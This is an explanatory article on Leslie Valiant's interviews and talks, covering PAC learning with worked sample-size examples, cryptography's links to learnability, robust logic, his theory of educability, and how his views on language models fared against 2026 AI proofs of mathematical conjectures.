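# Leslie Valiant's interviews and talks on learning, educability and AI

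## Who Leslie Valiant is and what he means by learning

Leslie Valiant is a computer scientist at Harvard University who won the 2010 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in large part for a mathematical definition of learning. He comes from Budapest, grew up in England, studied mathematics at King's College, Cambridge, and took a doctorate at Warwick on what machines can and cannot compute. He moved to Harvard in 1982 after posts at Carnegie Mellon, Leeds and Edinburgh. The award committee called his 1984 paper on learning perhaps his greatest contribution, in a commentary reprinted in MacTutor's *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award*. It also praised his work on counting problems, algebraic computation and parallel computers. Since the 1984 paper, he has applied his definition of learning to evolution, human education and the question of what people should expect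 and fear from AI.

He has done much of this in conversation. Full transcripts exist of three interviews: Michael Kearns's *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Leslie Gabriel Valiant* (2017), recorded for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the award; Sean Carroll's *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*, an episode of the podcast Mindscape (2024); and Guy Kawasaki's *Leslie Valiant*, an episode of the podcast Remarkable People (2024). The printed pieces, which were edited, are an interview in the magazine Communications of the ACM (2011), Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life* (2016), and Harvard Gazette's *When we say 'smart,' what do we mean?* (2024). Little text is available for the rest: a lecture abstract for the University of Oxford's *Catz Cosmos Lecture in Human-Centered AI*, a few quoted extracts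 from unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 541*, and a short description of his appearance on Tom Mitchell's podcast for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Interview in Communications of the ACM | Printed questions and answers |
| 28 January 2016 | Interview in Quanta Magazine | Edited and condensed text |
| 25 July 2017 | ACM oral history with Kearns | Full transcript |
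| 15 April 2024 | Mindscape, episode 272, with Carroll | Full transcript |
| 5 June 2024 | Remarkable People, episode 237, with Kawasaki | Full transcript |
| October 2024 | Harvard Gazette | Edited first-person piece, as told to a staff writer |
| 24 October 2024 | Lecture at the University of Oxford | Abstract only |
| May 2025 | unSILOed Podcast, episode 541 | Audio and video, with three short extracts in print |
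| 30 March 2026 | Tom Mitchell's podcast, Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Audio only |

### How he came to learning

For about ten years Valiant worked on computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem inherently needs. He thought it was perhaps the most basic part of computer science, so he told Carroll that it was no good unless it could help with the basic problems of the mind and AI. He looked at the topics AI researchers discussed at their conferences, including planning, search, reasoning, vision and learning, and asked which was fundamental. He settled on learning, though he has never offered much of an argument for the choice. In 2011 he told Communications of the ACM that he had "somehow" convinced himself and wasn't sure how. Six years later, talking with Kearns, he said the answer had been obvious once he asked the question.

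Valiant is clearer about what existing theories lacked. The dominant theories in AI came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, who used "learning" to mean reusing past experience to solve the same problem better next time, not generalizing from a sample. Statistics did deal with generalizing from a sample, and Valiant had once sat through about eight lectures on statistical inference, but he reasoned that if statistics explained cognition, somebody would have noticed by then. His technical question became "Why isn't statistics enough?" He read John Maynard Keynes's early book on probability and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and found nothing in them about how much data or computation is enough. Those omissions matter because, as he said in 2011, there is no real problem to solve if data and computation are infinite. A theory that ignores how much computation learning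 requires would class essentially everything as learnable.

Theorists were doubtful, and many thought learning was too ill-defined for science. Valiant considered it as reproducible as a falling apple. He pointed out to Quanta Magazine that children around the world learn thousands of new words every day. A colleague, probably at the conference where Valiant first presented the work, stood beside him to show support and asked, "Are you serious?"

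Valiant still considers feasible generalization from examples central. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), he wrote that it may well be the most spectacular cognitive phenomenon anyone will ever identify, and that it may remain the foundation of AI, though other ideas could still be useful.

### Probably approximately correct

The founding paper, Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), starts from the broad idea that a person or machine has learned a task if it acquired the program for it by any means other than explicit programming. The paper then narrows this to learning to recognize whether a concept applies to a given case. Researchers call the resulting model "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The award committee illustrates it with a junk mail filter.

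Describe each email by n yes/no features, such as whether it contains a link. Emails arrive independently of one another from some probability distribution D, which the learner does not know and which does not change. A true rule f separates junk from the rest, and the learner knows only that f belongs to a certain class of possible rules. The learner receives m emails with their correct labels and produces a rule h of its own. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with the truth on a fresh email from the same distribution:

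error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner has to bring this error down to ε or less ("approximately correct") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"). It needs ε because some kinds of email are so rare that it may never see one. It also needs δ because its sample may happen to be very unrepresentative, in which case its rule could be terrible.

Valiant brought the last requirement from complexity theory. A class of rules is efficiently learnable only if a single algorithm succeeds for every rule in the class, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ. The number of examples and the running time must grow polynomially, as fixed powers of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. He told Carroll informally that more effort should bring more accuracy, and that accuracy should not improve infinitesimally slowly.

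*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) presents this version as standard. The 1984 original differs in some details. It used one number, h, to set both allowances at 1/h. The learner received only positive examples, but it could also submit its own cases to an "oracle" that answered yes or no.

How many examples are enough? Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of rules that includes the true one, and always ends with a rule that fits every example it has seen. Then it needs no more than

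m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

In the proof, a rule is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring |H|e^(−εm) to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

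A junk-mail filter might join conditions on 20 features with "and", as in "junk if it contains a link and the sender is not in the address book". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion, but the logarithm of that number is only 21.97. With δ = 0.05 the second term adds 3.00, so an error of ε = 0.05 takes 24.97/0.05, or about 500 examples, and an error of 0.01 takes 2,497. Those 2,497 examples cover fewer than one in 400 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of features, yet with 95 percent confidence the learned rule is right on 99 percent of new mail. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 increases the 500 examples only to 624, while halving the error ε doubles the number.

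The learner also has to find a rule that fits. With 20 features, it is possible to try the billions of rules one by one. With 100 features there are about 5 × 10^47 rules, far too many to try, even though the bound requires only 2,258 examples at ε = 0.05. For "and" rules there is a quick method, which Servedio calls the elimination algorithm. It starts with a rule that both requires and forbids every feature, which makes 40 conditions for 20 features, so no email qualifies. For each junk email in the sample, the method removes the conditions that the email violates; the first email removes exactly 20. The rule left at the end fits all the examples. It can err only by letting junk through, because the method never removes a condition that belongs to the true rule.

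### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over many cases. Valiant told Carroll that anyone who knows the phrase "probably approximately correct" should see at once that using AI in a safety-critical application calls for great care, because "in your particular case, the promises are very weak."

A simple calculation supports Valiant's point. Suppose messages from a hospital make up 1 percent of someone's mail and a filter discards all of them as junk. If it makes no other mistakes, its error is 1 percent, so it meets the standard for ε = 0.01. This is a reason to measure a learned system's errors separately on the cases that matter most. It is hardly a reason to keep such systems out of hospitals, since no theorem limits the errors of human judgement.

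A second limit is that new cases have to come from the same distribution, D, as the examples. Theorists call the model "distribution-free", which can mislead, because it means only that D may be anything. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Junk mail fits this condition poorly, since its senders rewrite their messages to get past the filters. A mild shift does limited damage, since the error at most triples if no kind of email becomes more than three times as common as it was. The model gives no guarantee for kinds of email that never occurred under D.

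Valiant regarded this restriction as a merit in 1984. He wrote that teacher and learner need to agree only on nearly all "natural inputs", so nobody has to describe all possible worlds. He also suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. That suggestion goes well beyond a definition of learning. Examples may well leave a concept undefined in strange cases, but people also use explicit theories to reason about situations nobody has met.

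### Cryptography as the reverse of learning

Valiant calls cryptography "the flip side of learning". An eavesdropper who has collected many encrypted messages should still be unable to decode the next one, so a good cipher has to be a function that is hard to learn.

Learning can be computationally infeasible even when few examples are needed. An attacker who wants to predict a single bit of the output of a cipher with a 128-bit key faces 2^128 candidate rules, one for each key, yet at ε = δ = 0.05 the bound requires only 1,835 examples. The attacker can easily get that many, but has no feasible way to find a key that fits them among some 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. This is the substance of Valiant's complaint about statistics, since the cipher would count as learnable by statistical criteria alone.

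Valiant had already made the argument in general form in 1984. If a cipher withstands an attacker who can choose messages and see how they are encoded, then no feasible procedure can even approximate the encoding function from examples, so the function is not learnable. Yet anyone with the key can compute it quickly. So if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Kearns and Valiant later extended such results to Boolean formulae and finite automata, which are far simpler than general computer programs. All these results assume that certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard, which nobody has proved.

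Valiant admits that the middle ground between the easy functions and the ciphers is something "we don't understand so well". Much of what neural networks learn seems to fall there, and there is no full theory of why they succeed.

Research into these hard cases also led to "boosting", a practical technique for improving the accuracy of almost any basic learning algorithm. While trying to explain why some easy-looking problems had proved intractable, Kearns and Valiant defined "weak learning", in which a rule need only do slightly better than random guessing, and asked whether it was as powerful as full PAC learning. Successive work by Kearns, Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund showed, unexpectedly, that it was, and produced boosting. In 2011 Valiant told Communications of the ACM that boosting was perhaps the most powerful general learning method then known.

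Valiant also concluded that if people can learn only fairly simple concepts from examples alone, a teacher has to break a complicated one into simpler parts, name them and put them in order, much as a programmer would. He later included explicit instruction of this kind in what he calls educability.

### Skills without a theory, and the problem of induction

Valiant divides what people do into the "theoryful" and the "theoryless". Physics is theoryful because physicists believe they know the rules and derive their predictions from them. Most of everyday life is theoryless. People produce flowing sentences without being able to say how, and Valiant told Carroll that ChatGPT does too. PAC learning explains how such a skill can still be dependable. With enough examples and a feasible method, a learner can acquire the skill and check it on fresh cases without ever explaining it. But this assumes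 that the fresh cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A physicist can often calculate what will happen in conditions nobody has tried, while a theoryless skill gives no grounds for confidence in such conditions.

Valiant extends his idea of learning to evolution. He uses the word "ecorithm" for a learning algorithm that runs on any system in contact with an unpredictable world, whether a species, a brain or a computer. In a species, survival takes the place of the label on a training example, and mutation changes the rule being learned. He admits that the details are missing, including whether mutations are uniformly random, and he thinks nobody has yet explained how evolution achieved so much in the time available.

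Valiant's boldest philosophical claim is about the problem of induction: "I do think that computer science has solved it," he told Carroll. He added at once that computer science had given the problem one understandable meaning, and that philosophers sometimes use the word "induction" more generally. The problem, which philosophers associate with David Hume, is that no number of past observations logically guarantees the next one. Valiant read the philosophical literature on it in the 1980s and came away thinking the philosophers' efforts had faded out.

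The qualification matters because the PAC theorems assume much of what Hume doubted. They assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, and that the true rule belongs to a class the learner can handle. Without some regularity of this kind, learning fails. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, describe a Princeton class in which students tried to find the pattern in a list of zeros and ones. The student whose answers best fitted the first ten labels got 20 percent of them wrong, then 40 percent of the next ten. The labels came from coin flips, so any rule would, on average, miss half of the new ones.

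Learners can test their rules on fresh examples, as a defender of Valiant could point out. Such tests show whether a rule is accurate today, but not whether tomorrow's cases will come from the same distribution. To argue that they will because they always have is to use induction to justify induction. It is therefore too strong to say that Valiant "solved" the problem of induction. He turned a vague question into one with a numerical answer, by asking how many examples and how much computation are enough if the world is regular in certain ways. He had found nothing of the kind in Keynes or Carnap. PAC learning doesn't answer Hume's question of why anyone should expect the regularity to last.

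## What he says about deep learning, language models and reasoning

By 2017 neural networks were doing well at tasks that learning theory seemed to rule out. A neural network consists of many connected simple computing units, and training adjusts the strengths, or "weights", of the connections. A big enough network can compute anything a feasible program can, including a cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, no efficient method can learn every such network from examples. Kearns asked Valiant whether the success of deep learning had changed his views.

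Valiant answered that it had not. He said PAC learning defines what a learner should achieve, but leaves open how an algorithm achieves it and why. He compared deep learning with combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best of an enormous number of arrangements, such as the shortest delivery route. Exact methods may take exponential time, so people use shortcuts that work, though nobody understands when or why.

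Two years later, in the Strachey Lecture at Oxford, Valiant (2019) offered a partial explanation. He said that a learning method has no chance of learning every rule it can represent, but that the examples usually come from "a weaker world". The hardness theorems concern the hardest rules to learn in a class, such as those used in encryption, and recognizing flowers in photographs is not that kind of problem. This resolves the contradiction in Kearns's question but leaves open what makes the world simpler, which Valiant admitted is often very hard to identify.

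An older result shows that learning can be easy even when a closely related problem is hard. In the lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026) plays a clip in which Valiant says this was the result that persuaded people there was something in his model. An example is a rule for junk mail that joins many conditions with "and", where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "it contains a link, or it has an attachment, or the sender is new". Deciding whether any possible email satisfies such a rule is an NP-complete problem, and every known method can take exponential time. Yet an algorithm can learn the rule from examples in polynomial time. With 20 features, there are 9,120 possible conditions of this kind. The elimination algorithm works on these too, and by the bound for finite classes, about 126,000 examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.05. The learner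 doesn't have to solve the hard problem because it can ignore emails that almost never turn up.

Deep learning does have some theory behind it, though Valiant's comparison with shortcuts could suggest otherwise. Ordinary statistics can estimate a trained network's error rate, whatever goes on inside the network. A test on 10,000 fresh examples from the same distribution gives the error rate to within 1.4 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence.

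It is hard to predict that good result from the size of the network. For a network with 60 million weights of 32 bits each, ln|H| is about 1.33 billion, and the bound at ε = 0.05 requires about 27 billion labelled pictures. Networks of about that size have learned well from roughly a million. They can also fit a million random labels, so a good fit to the examples can't explain good predictions.

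Theorists have narrowed this gap by measuring the trained network instead of the whole class. If software can compress the network to C bits, then C ln 2 replaces ln|H|, and a network that compresses well gets a useful guarantee. With a million pictures and ε = 0.05, however, the 240 megabytes of weights would have to shrink to about 9 kilobytes. Looser versions of the argument give meaningful guarantees for some real networks, including large language models. But they apply only after somebody has trained and compressed the network. They don't answer the part of Kearns's question about why training tends to find compressible networks, and on which tasks it will.

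### The rising price of accuracy

Valiant thinks PAC learning captures the main thing that happens when people train a large network. He told Carroll in 2024 that the error falls along an "algebraic curve" as data increases, and that experiments confirm this. On such a curve, the error after m examples is proportional to m^(−a), where the constant a depends on the task, so halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data.

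| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the error | Fall in error from 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 49.9% |
| 0.06 | about 104,000 times | 33.9% |

The junk-mail bounds correspond to the first row. In his Oxford lecture, Valiant mentioned the second and third as acceptable rates. He also showed an experiment on predicting the next word in which the exponent was about 0.06, and called that good enough. This result satisfies his definition because the data needed grows as a fixed power of 1/ε, but that power is nearly 17, so "polynomial" is a generous standard here.

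When Carroll asked whether more data would remove the mistakes of language models, Valiant said the mistakes would probably go down, but the effort needed to reduce them further would keep growing.

Researchers usually plot a language model's "loss", the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Small changes in loss can matter a lot. A fall from 3 to 2 raises the typical probability of the right continuation from 5 percent to 13.5 percent. Loss also can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. So even when loss falls slowly, mistakes in, say, arithmetic may fall faster.

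The curve also doesn't show how fast AI will improve from year to year, because it relates error to effort for one method. A better method can have a lower or steeper curve, and a developer whose budget grows faster will move along the old curve sooner.

### Predicting the next token

In both of his 2024 podcast interviews, Valiant said that developers train language models to predict the next "token", roughly a syllable of text, from billions of examples. He said the models are very good at this and hard to beat. He told Carroll that any further ability, such as reasoning, is something people read into the models and would be very hard to prove. He thought researchers should look for such abilities, which might have arisen "by luck", but he also thought they quite likely weren't there.

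Valiant told Kawasaki that learning from billions of examples has effects that are "almost different in kind", because nobody had looked at such numbers before. He also had a psychological explanation for the excitement about language models. We are impressed by anyone who can string five coherent sentences together, he suggested, but this may be easier to do than we think.

This account is weakest where it infers what a model can do from what it is trained for. A training goal doesn't limit what a model may have to learn to meet it. For example, the most dependable way to predict the last line of a long calculation is to do the calculation. A model might instead rely on similar lines it has seen, and only experiments can show which it does, so Valiant's request for proof was fair. His doubts were also common at the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*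 (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them only after the summer of 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

His description of the training is also out of date. Developers still begin with next-token prediction, but they now add a lot of reinforcement learning. The model, still writing one token at a time, makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. If a program can check the answer, nobody has to supply a text for the model to imitate.

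### His own conjecture as a test

The proof Valiant had asked for came in 2026, when AI settled three mathematical conjectures. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how an OpenAI language model trained for general reasoning settled Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the best way to arrange dots. In July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when one can work back from a map's outputs to its inputs, according to Fortune (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI language model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than half a century. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes part of that success to a prompt telling the model not to give up.

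In the 1970s Valiant wondered why linear algebra, the most impressive algorithm he knew of, couldn't solve NP-complete problems. This led him to compare two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps for n rows. Valiant told Kearns that in 1976 he still didn't know whether permanents could be efficiently turned into determinants, and that the mathematician Dominic Welsh advised him that a way to do so would be publishable. In 1979 Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is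 an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, hours apart. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's model proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(ln n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any polynomial n^k, which equals exp(k ln n), so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Both proofs come with a formal version that a computer can check. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's formal version is about 73,000 lines long and that the same model found the result and wrote the paper. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques,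 according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

These results overturn Valiant's view that reasoning in such models was unproven and probably absent. Fluent prose can't explain them, because a proof checker tests every step and rejects wrong ones however well they are written. The companies publish successes and say less about failed attempts, which makes it hard to judge how often the models succeed, but a model could not produce 73,000 lines of valid argument by a lucky guess.

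Valiant's remark about fluency still holds for most other writing, where no checker exists and readers have to judge for themselves. Whether an answer can be checked also matters for his warnings about advice. He told Kawasaki that people shouldn't take a model's advice on an important decision, and told Carroll that nobody would let one decide what to do with their day. A formal proof guarantees that a particular answer is right, which PAC learning doesn't, but advice about a job or an operation has no such guarantee. It is sensible not to let one unchecked answer settle such a decision, though a human adviser offers no proof either. Valiant also complained that a model can't know yesterday's news, which no longer applies now that models can search the web.

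### Many learned rules and a forgiving logic

Valiant's plan for getting machines to reason still relied on learning, but it replaced the single big network with many "boxes", each trained to recognise its own concept, and a method for chaining their conclusions. Classical logic can't do the chaining because it tolerates neither errors nor contradictions, and learned rules contain both. He proposed to "distort" the reasoning until it fits the learning, and the resulting system is robust logic. In 2011 he told Communications of the ACM that it was aimed at tasks nobody yet understood how to do on any computing device.

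His example in the Oxford lecture was the question of whether Aristotle had a mobile phone. People can answer it without having read thousands of sentences about Aristotle's possessions, because they know roughly when he lived and when mobile phones appeared, and they combine the two facts.

In robust logic, reasoning happens in a small working memory, which Valiant calls the "mind's eye". It holds a scene with a handful of objects, though 20 or 30 would still be computationally feasible. The scene specifies a few facts about the objects and leaves most open. Outside this memory, the system keeps tens of thousands of learned predictors, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary, which any learning algorithm can produce. Each predictor computes whether its concept applies to the scene. The system adds the result to the scene as a new fact, which other predictors can then use. Words such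 as "every" and "some" refer only to the objects in the scene, so no rule has to be true of the whole universe.

Valiant's approach deals with two puzzles that troubled AI researchers who relied on logic. The first is what to conclude about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, if Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Valiant's answer is to accept the contradiction and learn an exception if the case matters. In the second, people told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then change their minds on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Valiant sees no paradox, because a speaker who mentions only "a bird" probably isn't talking about a penguin, and the system has learned from descriptions that were incomplete in the same way.

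The main promise is that combining rules reduces accuracy by only a limited amount. If two rules are each right 95 percent of the time, a conclusion that depends on both is right at least 90 percent of the time. More generally, if each of k rules errs on at most a fraction ε of the same set of cases, a conclusion that depends on all of them errs on at most a fraction kε, because it can be wrong only where at least one rule is wrong. Ten rules with 1 percent error each give at most 10 percent error. The errors need not be independent; if they were, the figure would be 9.6 percent.

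The phrase "the same cases" is important. Valiant told Carroll, speaking loosely, that if A implies B and B implies C, each with high probability, then A implies C with high probability. This can fail, as it does for penguins. "Penguins are birds" is always right and "birds fly" is right for nearly all birds, but chaining them gives the wrong answer for every penguin. The error over all birds is still small, as calculated. Robust logic can avoid the mistake if the predictor for flying has learned to account for penguins, which requires enough examples of them.

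Valiant had only modest experimental support for the scheme. Around 2009 he and Loizos Michael deleted words from Wall Street Journal sentences and compared how well learning alone and learning plus chained rules could guess the missing words. The system learned, for example, that if a bargain lowers something, the missing word may be "price". Across about 260 target words, chaining helped considerably with some, but for others any effect was too small to distinguish from noise. Valiant said that pure learning from large amounts of data is hard to beat, and that adding reasoning can also add noise. He also saw no easy source of training data, since a predictor learns little from examples described in terms the system only half understands.

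Language models reason by writing out intermediate steps as text and using that text to produce the next step, so a single network produces every step in the chain. Valiant was right that reasoning would need chaining, but wrong to expect that it would take a purpose-built logic or would first have to be confined to limited subjects. He had told Carroll that real reasoning would probably take too much computation in a system able to talk about everything.

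His design does make conclusions easier to explain. Each box may be opaque, but it predicts something people have a word for, so they can follow how one conclusion led to the next. A language model's written steps look like the same sort of explanation, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

His arithmetic applies to any chain of fallible steps, whatever produces them. With 1,000 steps and a 1 percent error in each, the kε bound on the probability of failure is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a checker finds the faulty step and the model can repair it before going on. Without such a check, a model is guaranteed to complete 100 steps correctly nine times out of ten only if each step fails at most once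 in 1,000 cases.

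## Educability and whether machines have it

Valiant thinks the word "intelligence" has not helped AI much, because nobody can say what behaviour would show that a person or a machine has it. In the early 1900s the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and more or less defined general intelligence as whatever lay behind the correlation. In unSILOed Podcast's *The Ingredients That Make Up Human and Artificial Educability* (2025), Valiant objects that this is "a purely statistical notion" and that calling someone intelligent is "almost like name-calling". As a small sign of the problem, he told Kawasaki that the A in SAT, the test many American students take, once stood for "aptitude", later stood for "assessment", and now officially stands for nothing. He also mentioned a report in which 24 experts on intelligence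 each defined it somewhat differently.

Valiant gave up on the word "intelligence" only recently. In the title of his Strachey Lecture, Valiant (2019) still asked whether one can define intelligence as a computational phenomenon. Five years later he told Harvard Gazette that the term was no longer useful for humans or machines, and in *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant (2024) added that "artificial general intelligence" would be no better.

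Valiant thinks AI advanced by pursuing learning, which does have a definition. Once researchers agreed on what counted as success, they could share data sets and compare algorithms on them, as they did from the mid-1980s. But he also told Carroll that neural networks did badly in these comparisons for a long time and became competitive only when the data sets grew.

Valiant's complaint about intelligence tests is less convincing. By his own account of learning, a rule can predict well even if nobody can explain it, and a college that uses test scores to predict grades relies on such a rule. The missing definition of intelligence is a bigger problem for engineers, since they can't work out what to build from a correlation between school marks.

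### Three capacities

Valiant asks which capability let humans create civilization, rather than what intelligence is. In the abstract of his 2024 Oxford lecture, published on OxTalks as *Educability*, he looks for a capability that both sets humans apart and explains their achievements. Humans emerged quickly by evolutionary standards, so he suspects that a few abilities came together, none of them very new. He calls the result educability and sets out the theory in *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024).

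One component of educability is learning from examples, which Valiant defines as PAC learning. He told Carroll that even animals 100 million years ago could do something like this, by learning to move towards the light if the food was there.

Another is chaining, which Valiant illustrates with planning how to get to dinner this evening. A person imagines the situation, uses one piece of knowledge to predict what an action would lead to, and then applies another piece of knowledge to the new situation. This happens in the "mind's eye", the working memory of his robust logic. Chaining is a general mechanism, and Valiant doesn't prescribe any particular way of reasoning. People can be born with specific methods, pick them up from experience or be taught them. He thinks the Age of Reason came about because a few scientists adopted methods of argument that worked well for physics, and that people's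 general ability to reason did not improve.

The remaining component is learning from instruction. Valiant told Kawasaki that a student can sit through thirty lectures on quantum mechanics and at the end "do a lot of stuff" without repeating any of the experiments. He bases the formal version of this component on Alan Turing's universal machine, a single machine that can carry out any program given to it as a description. A learner is teachable in this sense if it can take in an explicit recipe, formula or series of instructions and apply it to particular cases.

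### Is the combination unique to humans?

Valiant claims only that the combination is unique to humans. He told Carroll that any single feature can be found in some animal. Apes, for example, can watch a complicated way of getting food out of a tube and then repeat it. In his paper on the parameters of educability, he argues that no two of the three capacities would be enough. He compares them to Newton's laws of mechanics, which together describe a much richer system than any one of them does alone.

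In practice the claim depends mostly on what counts as instruction. Valiant told the Harvard Gazette that even the simplest animals can chain together what they have learned. If so, any animal that could also take instruction would be educable. A listener commenting on Carroll's website suggested honeybees, which learn from one another how to perform the waggle dance, which directs other bees to food. Valiant's formal definition answers this objection, because the dance conveys a few facts in a fixed format, while a lecture can convey any procedure. But open-ended instruction then becomes the distinguishing feature, and it is hard to see how anyone could give it without something like human language, so the combination explains less than Valiant suggests.

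The biologist Kevin Laland offers a rival explanation based on differences of degree. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*, human culture built on social learning and teaching that other social species already had. Econlib's *The Social Learning Animal* quotes Laland's claim that slightly more accurate copying can make short-lived habits "virtually immortal". For example, a skill with a 90 percent chance of surviving each handover between generations lasts ten generations on average, while one with a 99 percent chance lasts a hundred. Laland's explanation and Valiant's may both be right, since explicit instruction is a very accurate way of passing on a skill. The evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes, and *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) still described the subject as poorly understood.

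Valiant's theory is hard to test against history because of the timing he proposes. He guesses that educability may have existed 300,000 years ago, possibly in a species before ours, and that it became really useful only after people had accumulated enough knowledge to share. A capacity that old can't by itself explain why farming or science began when they did.

### Measuring it

Valiant thinks educability should be measurable if the concept means anything. He proposes a one-hour test of what people learn during the test itself, on a subject so obscure or artificial that previous knowledge wouldn't help. In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, his summary of the book, he also allows for a longer version measuring what someone gains from a one-semester course.

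Valiant told Kawasaki in 2024 that there had been no studies yet, and his paper that December still listed the design of a meaningful test as an open question. No study since then appears to have tried such a test on people. If scores closely matched IQ scores, the test would add little to existing ones, even if the definition is sound. A one-hour test also can't show whether people combine things they learned years apart, which is central to the theory. The book discusses long-term retention, but measuring it would take a much longer study.

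Without a test for educability, Valiant can't say how to increase it. When Kawasaki asked for tips for his teenage son, the most Valiant could suggest was being aware of how readily people absorb ideas. He proposes a research programme for education, which he argues relies largely on best practices, whereas medicine can draw on biology. Researchers compare teaching methods in classrooms but struggle to predict whether a method that worked in one setting will work in another. Valiant hopes that a better understanding of what happens in the learner will help. That is reasonable, but his theory hasn't yet produced a teaching method to try.

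Reviewers mostly liked the book. Library Journal recommended it for academic collections, and Andrew Robinson called it "complex but jargon-free" in Nature, as quoted on the bookseller Allstora's page *Importance of Being Educable*. In his New Yorker essay *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?* (2024), Joshua Rothman took it as a defence of reading widely, because people can't know in advance which knowledge they will need. None of these reviewers tested the theory experimentally.

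Walter Cummins, in a review of *The Importance of Being Educable*, was more critical. He thought the three capacities suited practical problems, such as building rockets, much better than philosophy or politics. He asked what a student whose teacher has guided them through Plato's *Republic* is supposed to apply it to. Valiant could reply that the student can use Plato's ideas to judge a real or imaginary government, since people chain ideas about fiction as easily as ideas about facts. But Cummins is right that such conclusions lack the kind of test that a rocket launch provides. Valiant told Carroll that the value of any model depends on how useful it turns out to be, and that "we don't know yet" how useful his will be.

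### Do language models qualify?

Valiant told Kawasaki that ChatGPT meets one of the three requirements for educability, learning from examples, and he made the same point about present-day AI in general in his December 2024 paper. But he told the Harvard Gazette that machines can be made educable and will probably move in that direction, and that people will eventually be unable to claim they are fundamentally different from machines.

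Language models now routinely do tasks that involve all three capacities. Suppose a company gives a model its new travel policy, which bans flights of less than 500 kilometres, and an employee asks whether to fly from Paris to Brussels. The model has to take in by instruction a rule that was not in its training data, recall from training examples roughly how far apart the cities are, and combine the two. Models can also carry out much longer chains of reasoning, as the AI proofs of Valiant's own conjecture showed. A model that can write and run programs can carry out an explicit procedure exactly, within limits of time and memory.

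*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested abilities close to those on Valiant's list, though its categories came from psychology and education research. In one experiment, models played games such as checkers and poker against a fixed opponent, with or without a written explanation of the rules and strategies. The explanation made the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, play worse in every game. Models with 14 and 32 billion weights played better with it in most games. Each result came from only 20 matches, so the margin of error is up to about 22 percentage points, and the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one game.

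The same researchers gave models written hints on six sets of logic and planning tasks, and the pattern was reversed. On average, the hints added 3.2 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights, but only 1.3 points for one with 72 billion. The largest model had written the hints itself, which may explain why they helped it less. Valiant's rule that previous knowledge must not help would exclude such a test. A better test would use an invented subject that no model could have encountered in training.

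Valiant recommends educability because its definition, like that of PAC learning, is behavioural. By that standard, a model that can take instruction and chain its knowledge has those capacities, even if its developers started by training it to predict text. Valiant told the Harvard Gazette that current AI systems "are not designed to be educable", but whether they meet a behavioural definition depends on what they can do.

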